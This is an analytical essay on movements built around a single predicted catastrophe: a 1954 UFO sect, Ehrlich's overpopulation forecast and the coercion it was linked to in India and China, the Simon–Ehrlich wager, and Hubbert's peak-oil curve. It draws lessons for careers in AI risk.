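# Movements that staked themselves on one predicted catastrophe, and what they imply for careers in AI risk

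## What it means for a movement to stake itself on one forecast

Some movements form around the forecast of a single disaster. Their members change careers, move house or give away money because they expect it, and they found organisations that would have no reason to exist without the forecast. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, people did this over population growth, the end of cheap oil and a date error in the world's computers. If the forecast is wrong, the members have to find another use for their skills, and those who sounded the alarm may be ignored the next time they do so. The failure may also harm allied causes, meaning separate causes that share people, funders, organisations or public image with the movement.

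People now ask this question about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, staff there and at the careers advice group 80,000 Hours coined the name in 2012. The movement's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, puts its following at tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries. They have paid for malaria nets, campaigned to get hens out of cages, and worked on pandemic policy and on AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. They compare problems by how large, tractable and neglected they are, and many choose their careers accordingly.

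The question became more pressing in April 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does as well as people or better on all tasks. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it granted that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off, but defended the bet as right on average across the ways things could go. One reader asked what would happen to its credibility if AI levelled off at impressive but not transformative abilities. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor, an outside observer who writes on society and industry, placed AI at the end of a list of predicted ends of civilisation that includes nuclear war, overpopulation, resource depletion and global warming. The grouping is loose, since it mixes forecasts that have expired with others that have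 not.

### Three conditions

A movement stakes itself on one forecast when it meets three conditions. Its members act on the forecast of a single catastrophe. They commit things they value and cannot easily recover, such as a career, their savings or a public reputation. Its organisations define themselves by the forecast, so an employee who stopped believing it would have little reason to stay.

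A disease charity meets only the second. The Against Malaria Foundation has distributed more than 500 million insecticide-treated nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that such nets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average. People who work there may well have given up better pay. But malaria kills people now, so the staff don't have to wait for a predicted event to prove them right or wrong. If nets stopped working in some region, they could find out within a few seasons and try something else.

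Environmentalism in general has too many forecasts to depend on any one of them. A person who joined over smog could move on to dirty rivers, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate, each with its own evidence. Landau-Taylor unkindly describes such moves as a search for new reasons to expect that industry will end the world. Even if he is right, environmentalism survived the loss of a theme, which a movement staked on one forecast could not easily do. A particular environmental organisation can still stake itself on one forecast, so the definition works better for groups than for broad currents of opinion.

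Scholars disagree about whether a sect that sets a date has staked itself on one forecast, though it looks like the purest example. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. One of them, the physician Charles Laughead, lost his post at Michigan State University's health centre after trying to convert his student patients. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group under false pretences. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the believers clung to the prophecy after it failed and began to recruit.

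In *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, Melton (1985) argued that a prediction is one of several supports for such groups, alongside their cosmology, rituals and friendships, and that they do not form around it. If the prediction were the organising principle, he wrote, its failure "logically would be fatal to the group", but he thought groups generally carried on. By 1985, several million people belonged to groups descended from the followers of William Miller, whose expectations collapsed in the Great Disappointment of 1844.

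The evidence that movements survive failed prophecies is weaker than Melton thought. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used newly unsealed archives to argue that Martin recanted, that her group dissolved and that it stopped recruiting. Kelly also reports that, of five cases Melton had cited as survivals, two disintegrated at once, one lost a large part of its members and nobody can verify what happened to another. Historians more easily find the sects that lasted, so a survey of known sects will overstate how many do. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief after the prophecy failed.

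Both can be right. The group that had gathered around the date fell apart, but several members kept the interest in flying saucers they had held before they met Martin. The more a sect depends on the date to hold it together, the better it fits the definition, and Martin's circle probably fitted better than Miller's did. Melton's logic also leads us to expect that a secular organisation with no purpose beyond its forecast will close when the forecast fails, while one with other purposes will fall back on them.

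The effort to prevent the Year 2000 computer failure (Y2K) fits only in part. Remediation, the work of finding and repairing date errors in computer systems before 1 January 2000, concerned one event with a firm date. But most of the people who did it were salaried employees of banks, utilities and government departments, which had other business to return to in January. A minority expected the failures to bring down society and prepared for collapse. They resemble a movement staked on one forecast, but what happened to either group tells us little about the other.

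Effective altruism as a whole does not meet the third condition, by its own account. *Effective altruism in depth* says the movement's focus "could easily change" because principles such as impartiality, rather than projects, define it. But this is a statement of intent, and jobs, money and expertise may not move as easily as the principles allow. 80,000 Hours, for example, kept its principles but announced that it would do little or no research on careers in causes unrelated to AI.

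### Four verdicts on a forecast

A dated forecast gives a time by which the predicted event should have happened, so people can check whether it was wrong. Landau-Taylor notes that the most careful theorists of catastrophe describe possible scenarios and avoid saying that their fears will come true, with the side effect that nobody can publicly prove them wrong.

The forecast behind the 80,000 Hours announcement has only a loose date. 80,000 Hours originally wrote that it was plausible that companies would develop AGI by 2030. It later changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thought 2030–2035 more likely than the years before 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. An uneventful 2030 would be only weak evidence against a forecast of what is plausible. A commenter, untanglerfish, wanted a public commitment to return to the broader focus if, for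 example, AI investment fell below a stated sum or models missed a stated benchmark by 2030. The organisation wrote that it planned to identify signs that would make it reconsider, but the announcement gives no thresholds.

Once a forecast's date has passed, there are four possible verdicts on it. Suppose an engineer warns a town that the dam above it will burst by the end of 2030.

- The forecast is refuted if the dam still stands, nobody has touched it, and a survey shows that the engineer misread the drawings. The event did not happen and was not going to.
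- It is postponed if the dam stands but the cracks are real and still widening. The event may yet come.
- It is averted if the dam stands because the town drained the reservoir and rebuilt the wall.
- It is borne out if the dam bursts.

On New Year's Day 2031 the townspeople see the same dry streets under the first three verdicts. A successful warning (averted) and a false alarm (refuted) look alike afterwards because nothing happens in either case. This is called the prevention paradox, though epidemiologists use that phrase for the fact that most cases of a disease can come from the many people at low risk of it. Telling the two apart takes evidence beyond the outcome, such as what happened to an unrepaired dam of the same design in the next valley. Real verdicts can also be mixed. If a town rebuilds ten dams and only one was in danger, the warning was right about one and wrong about nine.

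The movement's own account is poor evidence here, because believers have a motive to choose any verdict except refuted. Melton summarises three responses to a failed date, originally proposed by the sociologist Joseph Zygmunt, that roughly match the other three verdicts. A group may say that it got the date wrong, which amounts to postponed. It may say that some force interfered, which is close to averted. On the morning of 21 December, for example, Martin produced a message saying that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Or a group may say that the event took place after all. The Universal Link, a network of spiritualist groups that began in England, expected a visible "nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. A year later one of its American members, Nellie Cain, wrote that there was ample evidence of a cosmic outpouring of spiritual energies.

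Secular movements are also tempted to say that a predicted disaster was postponed or averted, but they have better means of checking. Some of these claims are true, so each one deserves a test rather than automatic disbelief.

A forecast given as a probability needs more care. If the engineer had put the chance of a burst at 10%, a 2031 without one would hardly count against her, and rebuilding the wall might have been sensible even if the old one would have held. People buy fire insurance for the same reason. It is also too early for a verdict on AI risk. According to *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter on the field's donors, some of the concerns may be borne out only in the future, which limits useful feedback on which strategies work. A forecast whose period has not ended is pending and should not be counted as postponed.

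### The correlated bet

In a correlated bet, many people rely on the same assumption, so they are all right or all wrong together. Suppose a thousand people each pick a cause with a 10% chance of proving worthwhile.

Suppose first that 1,000 people each pick a different cause, and that each person has an independent 10% chance of having chosen well. On average, 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 of them will have done so. The standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically strays from that average, is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, so the number will nearly always lie between about 80 and 120. The chance that none of them chose well is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10⁴⁵.

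If all thousand people instead pick the same cause, there is a 10% chance that all of them succeed and a 90% chance that none do. The mean is still 100, but the result is always either 900 above it or 100 below it, so the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 900² + 0.9 × 100²) = 300. With ten independent causes and a hundred people in each, the standard deviation falls between those of the other two cases.

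| How the thousand people choose | Expected successes | Standard deviation | Chance that nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand independent causes | 100 | about 9.5 | practically zero |
| Ten independent causes, a hundred people in each | 100 | about 95 | about 35% |
| One cause | 100 | 300 | 90% |

People can also share an assumption without sharing a cause. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's results, the standard deviation becomes √(90 × (1 + 999ρ)). A correlation of 0.01 raises it to about 31, more than three times the figure for independent results.

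Concentrating on one cause may still be the right choice. Someone who cares only about the expected total should be indifferent between the rows of the table. If the shared cause had slightly better odds, say 15%, that person should prefer it, because the expected number of successes would rise to 150 even though the chance of total failure would still be 85%. 80,000 Hours defended its choice with this reasoning. It also argued that there is a window of opportunity before laws and norms about AGI settle, and that urgency would favour many people moving at once.

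The toy model leaves out several reasons not to stake everything on one forecast. The thousandth person to join a cause usually adds less than the first. A movement in which a hundred people have succeeded also has funders, reputations and experienced staff to try again with, while one in which everybody has failed together may have none of these. Because today's result affects what the movement can do next, the spread of outcomes matters even to someone who cares only about totals.

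The model takes the 10% as given, but in practice the people who bet also estimate the odds. If they all based their estimates on the same few arguments, a thousand people agreeing is not much more evidence than one person's view. The forum post *How much EA analysis of AI safety as a cause area exists?* raised this concern about AI safety, asking whether the people convinced by it were a fairly homogeneous group with "highly correlated biases" or a wide range of people. A shared error of that kind would lower the mean as well as widen the spread, and the movement's members would be badly placed to notice it.

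Most of the historical evidence on how much a movement loses when such a bet fails comes from three cases. The first is the overpopulation alarm of the 1960s and 1970s. Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* in 1968, and in the same year activists founded Zero Population Growth (ZPG), a US membership organisation that renamed itself Population Connection in 2002. The second is the peak-oil activism of the 2000s. At its core were the peakists, who believed that world oil production would soon peak and that the peak would bring severe economic or social collapse. The third is the Y2K effort of the late 1990s. The calendar fixed its date, 1 January 2000, which left very little room for postponement.

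## Overpopulation: a dated forecast that failed and remedies that did harm

Before 1968 few people outside biology had heard of Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford entomologist who studied butterflies and the plants they feed on. According to The Conversation's *A long fuse*, his book *The Population Bomb* sold more than two million copies and went through 20 reprints by 1971, and he appeared more than 20 times on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show*. He also became the first president of Zero Population Growth (ZPG), which campaigned on his forecast.

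Ehrlich (1968) began *The Population Bomb* by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". The first edition placed the famines in the 1970s. In the revised edition of 1971, he extended the period, writing that in the 1970s and 1980s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" whatever crash programmes anyone began. He predicted that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve to death in each year of the 1970s, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Anyone with the right statistics could check these predictions by 1990.

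### Compound growth against the harvest

The argument started from how quickly populations double. If a country has 30 births and 10 deaths a year for every thousand people, its population grows by 2% a year. Because the added people have children too, the population doubles in about 35 years rather than 50. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time. Ehrlich reckoned that the human population had once taken about a thousand years to double. It took 200 years to double to one billion, around 1850, and 80 more to reach two billion. Kenya, Turkey and the Philippines were now doubling in less than 27 years.

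He attributed the speed-up mostly to falling death rates. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, began using DDT against malarial mosquitoes in 1946, and its death rate dropped from 22 per thousand in 1945 to 10 in 1954, while births continued as before. More than 40% of people in poor countries were under 15 and would soon have children of their own. A country whose population doubles in 25 years has to double its food, power supply and number of doctors in that time just to keep living standards from falling.

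Ehrlich did not think farmers could keep up with population growth. In his account, food production in poor countries kept pace until about 1958 and then fell behind. In 1966, after two years of farming disasters, the world had some 70 million more people and no matching increase in food, which left 2% less for each person. The United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop, nine million tons, to India that year.

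Many scientists found this plausible, and the argument had been around for some time. *The Post War Intellectual Roots of the Population Bomb* (Desrochers and Hoffbauer, 2009) traces it to two bestsellers of 1948, Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet* and William Vogt's *Road to Survival*. Even Norman Borlaug, who bred the wheat that did most to prove Ehrlich wrong, said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that it had won a breathing space of about three decades, and that its success would not last unless population growth slowed. Ehrlich reported that the people closest to the new varieties expected them to gain "a decade or two" at best.

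Some experts also disagreed at the time. Ehrlich complained that the good harvests of 1967 had made some specialists at the US Department of Agriculture somewhat optimistic. The economist Ester Boserup had argued in 1965 that growing populations push farmers to work their land more intensively, so food supply rises partly in response to population.

### The record

In the table below, population and fertility figures are rounded United Nations estimates. Food figures, in calories available per person per day, are rounded from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Famine deaths are sums from the World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024), which lists famines that killed about 100,000 people or more. Deaths from a famine that ran from one decade into the next are spread evenly over its years.

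| Decade | World population at its start | Calories per person per day at its start | Births per woman at its start | Famine deaths during the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 3.7 billion | about 2,370 | 4.8 | about 4.2 million |
| 1980s | 4.4 billion | about 2,500 | 3.7 | about 1.6 million |
| 1990s | 5.3 billion | about 2,630 | 3.3 | about 1.0 million |
| 2000s | 6.1 billion | about 2,700 | 2.7 | about 0.5 million |

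Ten million deaths a year would have totaled 100 million over the 1970s. The list has about 4 million, nearly a million of them from the Biafran war in Nigeria, which was already under way when the decade began.

This comparison is a little unfair to Ehrlich. He counted malnourished children who died of ordinary infections, while the foundation counts only distinct episodes of mass starvation. By his wider standard, millions of people did die of hunger every year, but that was also true before 1968, and he predicted that things would get much worse. The death rate is a better test because it does not depend on how anyone classifies a death. Two hundred million extra deaths over twenty years would have raised it by more than 2 per thousand, but it fell from about 12 per thousand in 1970 to about 9 in 1990.

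The famines that did happen mostly had causes other than overpopulation. The largest of the 1970s killed about 1.5 million people in Bangladesh in 1974. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) reports that food prices there soared although food per person had not fallen. On one account, severe floods led people to expect a shortage, and their panic buying caused one. The World Peace Foundation also lists the after-effects of civil war and an American cut-off of food aid as causes. The Khmer Rouge caused the next largest famine, which killed 1.2 million people in Cambodia. Drought, a war against rebels and the forced resettlement of farmers combined to cause the Ethiopian famine of 1983–85.

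Famine deaths have fallen even more steeply over a longer period. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates about 130 million famine deaths between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million from 1970 to 2022. It also warns of a reversal, since famine deaths in the latest five years matched the total for 1990–2000. War accounts for much of the recent toll, for example in Yemen and Ethiopia's Tigray region.

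### Higher yields and smaller families

Between 1970 and 1990 the world's population grew by about 44% and food per person rose by about 11%, so the total food supply must have grown by about 60%. Most of that increase came from higher crop yields.

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall. If a farmer gives them a lot of nitrogen fertiliser, the heads grow heavy, the stalks topple and much of the grain rots on the ground. Borlaug in Mexico, and rice breeders in the Philippines, bred in genes for short, stiff stalks. The new plants could take far more fertiliser without falling over, and they put a larger share of their growth into grain. Many were also insensitive to day length, so a farmer with irrigation could grow a second crop each year. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Average crop yields worldwide have tripled in six decades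 (Our World in Data, 2025).

Ehrlich had already objected that optimists counted only calories, when people also need protein and vitamins. That was a fair point about the 1960s, and cereals did lead the early gains. But Our World in Data's *The world population grew fast over the last 60 years* shows that fruit and vegetable output has also grown faster than population.

He also failed to foresee that parents in poor countries would soon have fewer children. He knew that this had happened in rich countries, where children had become an expense instead of farm labour, but for poor countries he dismissed it as a change "of which there is no sign". It was already happening in Costa Rica, one of his own examples. He wrote that the country's population was doubling every 17 years and asked where the food for twice as many people would come from in 1983. Costa Rican women had about seven children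 each around 1960 and fewer than four by the late 1970s, and by 1983 the population had grown by about 60% instead of doubling. Similar declines followed across most of Asia and Latin America as more infants survived, girls stayed longer at school and contraceptives became easier to get. The growth rate of world population peaked at about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s, just as the book came out.

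Higher yields account for nearly all of the failure of Ehrlich's forecast. If the population had kept growing at 2% a year from 1970, it would have reached about 5.5 billion in 1990. It actually reached 5.3 billion, so smaller families reduced the number of people to feed by only about 3% during the forecast's own period. Falling fertility matters to whether the disaster was only postponed. If only yields had changed, Ehrlich's supporters could have said that better seeds had delayed the disaster and it was still coming. But fertility fell too, and the UN now expects world population to peak in the 2080s at a little over ten billion. Farmers could still fail to feed that many people, since climate change and shrinking groundwater threaten harvests, but a forecast of that failure would rest on different reasons from Ehrlich's dated forecast, which was refuted.

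Population growth also turned out to be a poor predictor of which countries would go hungry. Our World in Data's *Does population growth lead to hunger and famine?* (2018) found that many countries with fast-growing populations had cut hunger substantially.

### Did the warning avert the famine?

In *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich*, a Publishers Weekly interview marking the book's fortieth anniversary, the Ehrlichs conceded that the Green Revolution, the spread of new seeds, had been more successful than they expected. This suggests that events surprised them, whereas defenders of the alarm can say that the famine never came because frightened people acted. The interview's introduction differed from the Ehrlichs' account, crediting progress with heading off some of the more dire predictions. The Ehrlichs still stood by their warning, and *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich,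 2009) calls the book's basic message even more important than it was forty years earlier.

Ehrlich's original wording largely rules out this defence. He allowed that programmes to grow more food could save many lives, but he said that hundreds of millions would starve in spite of them. If crash programmes stopped the famine, that prediction was wrong.

*The Population Bomb* also came too late to have prompted the new crop varieties. Borlaug started work in Mexico in 1944. In 1966, rice breeders in the Philippines released their best-known variety, IR8, and India ordered 18,000 tons of Borlaug's wheat seed. Farmers were already planting the seeds when the book appeared in May 1968. Smaller families made so little difference before 1990 that the book could not have averted the famine through birth control either, even if it had caused every avoided birth.

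A broader version of the defence is stronger. American foundations paid for crop research partly out of fear of hunger in Asia, which the writers of 1948 had helped to spread, and American grain kept many Indians alive in 1966 and 1967. These earlier, less fatalistic warnings probably did save lives, but Ehrlich added the claim that it was too late to prevent famine.

Sub-Saharan Africa is the closest available test of what would have happened without the Green Revolution. The new crops and methods largely bypassed the region, and its population grew faster than that of any other. FAO figures put its food supply at about 2,060 calories per person per day in the mid-1960s and almost exactly the same in the mid-1980s. That is a very poor diet, and the region suffered most of the famines of the 1980s. Yet its food output roughly kept up with a population that had grown by well over half, and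 famines killed about 1.6 million people there that decade.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Julian Simon, an economist then little known outside his field, thought that people respond to shortages in ways that end them. When a material becomes expensive, they use less of it, look for more, find substitutes and recycle, and the price ends up lower than before. Tired of arguing, he offered to bet up to $10,000 that raw materials would not become more expensive, and let his opponent choose the materials. Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren. *Luck or Insight*, a Human Progress reply to Simon's critics, reports that Simon himself then cut the stake to $1,000, on the ground that the principle mattered more than the money.

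The bet, whose contract the parties signed in October 1980, worked as follows.

1. Ehrlich's side chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and made a notional purchase of $200 worth of each at September 1980 prices.
2. In September 1990 the two sides would price the same quantities again, after adjusting for inflation.
3. If the basket cost more than $1,000, Simon would pay the difference. If it cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay.

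A fall of 24% in one metal's price therefore moved $48 in Simon's favour. Ehrlich's side could never lose more than $1,000, because a price cannot fall below zero, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. All five metals became cheaper. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) reports that, in yearly average prices, tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by about 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly. The basket's value fell to about $424, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

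The winner of the bet would have depended on when it started, though Simon's admirers have treated the cheque as proof of his view of the world. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) tests the same bet over all 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of them, with an average gain of 10.5%, and 59% of the 25-year periods. The actual decade was among the 15 worst for him. The investor Paul Kedrosky found that Simon would have won eight of the ten bets starting in the 1980s and Ehrlich six of the ten starting in the 1990s, according to Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010).

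Simon's side responded by changing the measure. Human Progress priced each metal in the hours a blue-collar worker must work to buy it, and on data through 2019 Simon wins 54.2% of the periods. Excluding the years when the United States was at war, on the basis of a war clause in the contract, raises his share to 69.9%. Pricing in hours is a reasonable test of whether people can afford more metal, but a weaker test of whether metal is scarce, because anything whose price rises more slowly than wages counts as more abundant.

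These percentages are less precise than they look. Periods starting in 1950 and 1951 share nine years of prices, so the 98 periods contain only about ten decades that do not overlap. Ten tosses of a fair coin give one side a majority of at least six to four about three-quarters of the time, so chance could easily produce a majority of 61% or 54%. When Our World in Data ran a separate bet on each metal for each decade since 1900, the two men split the wins about evenly.

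Simon does better over very long periods, though the result still depends on the end date. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, finds that Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900. By 2024, after China's boom and the war in Ukraine, only copper and nickel were cheaper than in 1900. Only copper and chromium were more expensive in 2024 than in 1980. Our World in Data sides with Simon because the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900, and 250 times as much nickel, at similar prices.

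Suppose Ehrlich's view implied that Simon had a 20% chance of winning the bet Ehrlich lost in 1990, and Simon's view implied 60%. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should then have favoured Simon's by three to one, which is a real shift but leaves a good deal of doubt. The bet did show that Ehrlich was too confident, since he could have picked any material and the five he picked all fell in price. It could not show that resources never run short, because metal prices over a decade depend heavily on recessions, cartels and wars. It also had no bearing on the famine forecast, which had already failed by then and would have failed whatever happened to metal prices.

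Simon offered a rematch with the stake raised to $20,000, but it never took place. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed betting on environmental indicators, including global temperature, instead of metals, and Simon refused because the indicators did not measure human welfare directly. Over the next ten years, most of the measurable indicators moved as Ehrlich and Schneider had predicted.

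### Calls for compulsion

If hundreds of millions are about to die, a government can justify harsh measures. Ehrlich wanted population control in the United States through changed values, "but by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". He also discussed an Indian minister's suggestion that the government sterilise every man with three or more children. He thought the United States should have pressed India to do it and supplied helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors, and he described this as coercion in a good cause. He also backed a scheme by William and Paul Paddock, an agronomist and a retired diplomat, whose *Famine 1975!* (1967) urged the United States to stop sending food to countries they considered beyond saving, including India. The United States never adopted the scheme, and within a few years it was clear from India's harvests that the Paddocks had badly misjudged the country.

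The ecologist Garrett Hardin similarly argued in *Science* in December 1968 that the freedom to have children would ruin everyone, and recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". In 1969 Bernard Berelson, president of the Population Council, a research body that promoted family planning, reviewed the proposals then in circulation, including licences to have children and a drug in the water supply to lower fertility. He judged the harsher ones unworkable or unethical, so some people in the field saw the danger of such measures.

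### India's Emergency

In June 1975, after a court convicted her of breaking election law, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his personal campaigns. In April 1976 the government announced a population policy that tied part of the states' funding to their family planning results and let them pass laws for compulsory sterilisation. Only Maharashtra's legislature passed one, and it never came into force.

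Indian state governments set sterilisation quotas for teachers, policemen and clerks, and withheld their pay if they failed to bring in enough people. Elsewhere officials refused ration cards, licences or medical care to people who could not show a sterilisation certificate. In November 1976 police surrounded the village of Uttawar in Haryana before dawn and took hundreds of men away for vasectomies.

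The Shah Commission, which the next government set up, counted 2.6 million sterilisations in 1975–76 and 8.1 million in 1976–77, nearly twice that year's target. It recorded 1,774 deaths connected with the operations and hundreds of complaints that doctors had sterilised unmarried people. Voters voted Mrs Gandhi out in March 1977. The number of vasectomies fell from about 6.2 million in 1976–77 to fewer than 200,000 the following year and has never recovered. The campaign had discredited a safe and simple operation, and India's family planning programme came to rely on sterilising women, which takes more serious surgery.

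Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* overstates the effect of Ehrlich's book on India when it says in its subtitle that the book "triggered a wave of repression around the world". The Indian government had run a family planning programme since 1952, and some states were paying people to accept sterilisation well before the book appeared in 1968. Western pressure also predated the book. In 1965–67 President Lyndon Johnson held back wheat shipments to press India to reform its farming and take birth control more seriously. The coercion became possible because Mrs Gandhi had suspended civil liberties, which she did to stay in power.

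The foundations, aid agencies and campaigners that had urged governments to curb population growth had a part in the coercion in India. Matthew Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* (2008) describes how foreign donors helped pay for India's programme and kept supporting it as reports of force came in. Robert McNamara, president of the World Bank, visited in November 1976 and praised the government's political will. American aid for population programmes grew from about $35 million in the 1968 budget year, which Congress had settled before Ehrlich's book came out, to more than $120 million in 1972. The book was a bestseller and kept the subject on television, which probably made that growth easier, but nobody has shown that it changed a decision in Delhi. In the 1976 policy, Indian officials rejected waiting for education and economic development to bring fertility down, an argument they clearly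 shared with Western campaigners.

### China's one-child policy

China's leaders had less contact with Western campaigners and more control over their own population. During the 1970s their "later, longer, fewer" campaign used a good deal of force to press couples to marry late, leave long gaps between births and have few children. In 1979 they began to promote one child per couple, and in September 1980 the Communist Party published an open letter asking its members to comply. Local officials enforced the limit with fines, dismissals and compulsory operations. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors carried out about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions. Many parents who wanted a son aborted or abandoned daughters, and by the mid-2000s there were about 120 boys for every 100 girls at birth. The government did not allow all couples a second child until 2016.

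China's one-child policy drew directly on Western forecasting, though not through Ehrlich. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces the connection in *Just One Child* (2008). At a conference in Helsinki in 1978, the missile scientist Song Jian came across European work that applied the mathematics of control systems to population. That work drew on *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a set of computer projections of resource exhaustion and collapse commissioned by the Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen and scientists. Back in China, Song projected that the population would pass four billion by 2080 if women went on having three children each, and he recommended a rapid move to one child for nearly everyone. His charts reached the Communist Party's top leaders in early 1980.

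China's leaders also had an economic reason to want fewer births. Deng Xiaoping had promised to multiply income per person by the end of the century, and reducing births was the quickest way to raise a per-person average. Party documents were already recommending one child, and two at most, in 1978, before Song's projections circulated. His work seems to have helped turn that advice into a nearly universal rule by making the alternative look like a catastrophe that scientists had calculated.

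By then most of the intended fall in fertility had already happened. Chinese women had about 5.8 children each in 1970 and about 2.7 in 1979. Fertility also fell steeply in Thailand and South Korea, which never imposed a one-child limit. The policy can therefore account for only a fraction of the 400 million births that Chinese officials have often said it prevented.

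## Peak oil: sound geology and a wrong assumption about prices

The oil in the ground formed over hundreds of millions of years and cannot be regrown like a crop, so yearly production must eventually reach a maximum and then decline. People who warned of that maximum, called peak oil, had a better reason to expect it than Ehrlich had to expect famine, but they were wrong about when it would come and what would follow.

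### Hubbert's curve

In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told a meeting of the American Petroleum Institute in San Antonio that US oil production would peak within about fifteen years. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956), he reasoned from two facts. Production of a finite resource must start and end at zero, and the area under the curve of yearly production equals the total amount ever extracted.

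Hubbert drew the curve on a chart where each rectangle represented 25 billion barrels. He put the US total at 150 billion barrels, or six rectangles, and drillers had already extracted a little over two. Production was still rising, so the peak lay ahead. But the remaining oil also had to cover a long decline, so the peak could not be far off, and he placed it at about 1965.

As Deming (2023) explains in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, Hubbert drew these curves by hand and only later based them on an equation. He chose the logistic, which a Belgian demographer had devised to describe population growth:

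P = rQ(1 − Q/K)

P is the oil produced in a year, Q is all the oil extracted so far, K is the total that people will ever extract, and r is the initial growth rate of production. While Q is small, the bracket is close to 1 and production grows at a rate of nearly r a year. As Q approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero because the remaining oil is harder to find and extract. Production peaks at rK/4 barrels a year, when half of K has been extracted, and then falls as gradually as it rose.

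The peak is ln((K − Q)/Q) ÷ r years away. Suppose r is 5% a year and Q, the oil already extracted, is 900 billion barrels, roughly the total in the early 2000s.

- If K is 2,000 billion barrels, ln(1,100/900) is about 0.20, which puts the peak about 4 years away.
- If K is 3,000 billion barrels, ln(2,100/900) is about 0.85, which puts it about 17 years away.

A 50% larger total makes the wait for the peak four times as long, and the wait grows further if the forecaster also has to match current output. The formula puts output for the present year at 24.75 billion barrels with the smaller total, close to the true figure at the time, but at 31.5 billion with the larger one, which is much too high. Lowering r to about 3.9% corrects this and moves the peak to nearly 22 years away.

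Forecasters can estimate K by adding up the oil in known fields and guessing how much is in undiscovered ones. *World peak oil production still years away*, in Oil & Gas Journal, describes how Hubbert later estimated K from the production record. Dividing the equation by Q gives P/Q = r − (r/K)Q, so a plot of P/Q against Q should be a straight line that reaches zero at Q = K. The forecaster no longer has to guess about undiscovered fields, but has to assume that the line will stay straight.

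### A forecast that held for 38 years

Hubbert also drew a second curve in case his total was 50 billion barrels too low. The extra oil, equal to eight more fields the size of East Texas, delayed the peak only until about 1970.

US production did peak in 1970, as Hubbert had forecast, though at 3.5 billion barrels rather than the 3 billion or so he expected. Output then fell for 38 years, to 1.8 billion barrels in 2008. Hubbert became famous after the Arab oil embargo of 1973 quadrupled prices. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter told Americans that world production could probably keep rising for only another six or eight years.

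People drew stronger conclusions from Hubbert's success than it justified. The correct date came from the estimate of total US oil that he had thought less likely, and the peak didn't show how much oil there was. According to Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament*, other estimates of the US total in the early 1960s ranged from about 400 billion to 1,000 billion barrels. Those look too high for the drilling methods of the time, but Hubbert's was certainly too low. By the end of 2021 Americans had extracted 239 billion barrels, and they were still producing more each year than in 1970.

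Deming thinks the method was always unsound, because Hubbert knew that an oil region can have more than one peak. Hubbert's own paper included a chart of Illinois, where production peaked early in the century and then reached a second peak about four times higher in 1940, after geologists began finding buried deposits with seismographs. Yet he drew a single peak for the whole country. Deming concludes that such a curve has little or no predictive value, which seems too strong given the 38 years of decline. The evidence from Illinois and the long decline fits a more modest conclusion, that the curve works as long as drillers keep working the same kinds of deposit by similar methods, but can't predict when they will stop.

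Hubbert did not predict a collapse in his 1956 paper. He pointed out that other fossil fuels could yield liquid fuel for a long time, and he spent much of the paper arguing that uranium could replace all fossil fuels.

### From a peak to a collapse

Hubbert had also estimated the world's total at 1,250 billion barrels and predicted that production would peak in about 2000. The petroleum geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère revived his method in *The End of Cheap Oil* (*Scientific American*, March 1998), which forecast that production of conventional oil would begin to decline before 2010. Conventional oil is, roughly, crude that flows from ordinary wells, as opposed to tar sands, very heavy oils and oil locked in tight rock.

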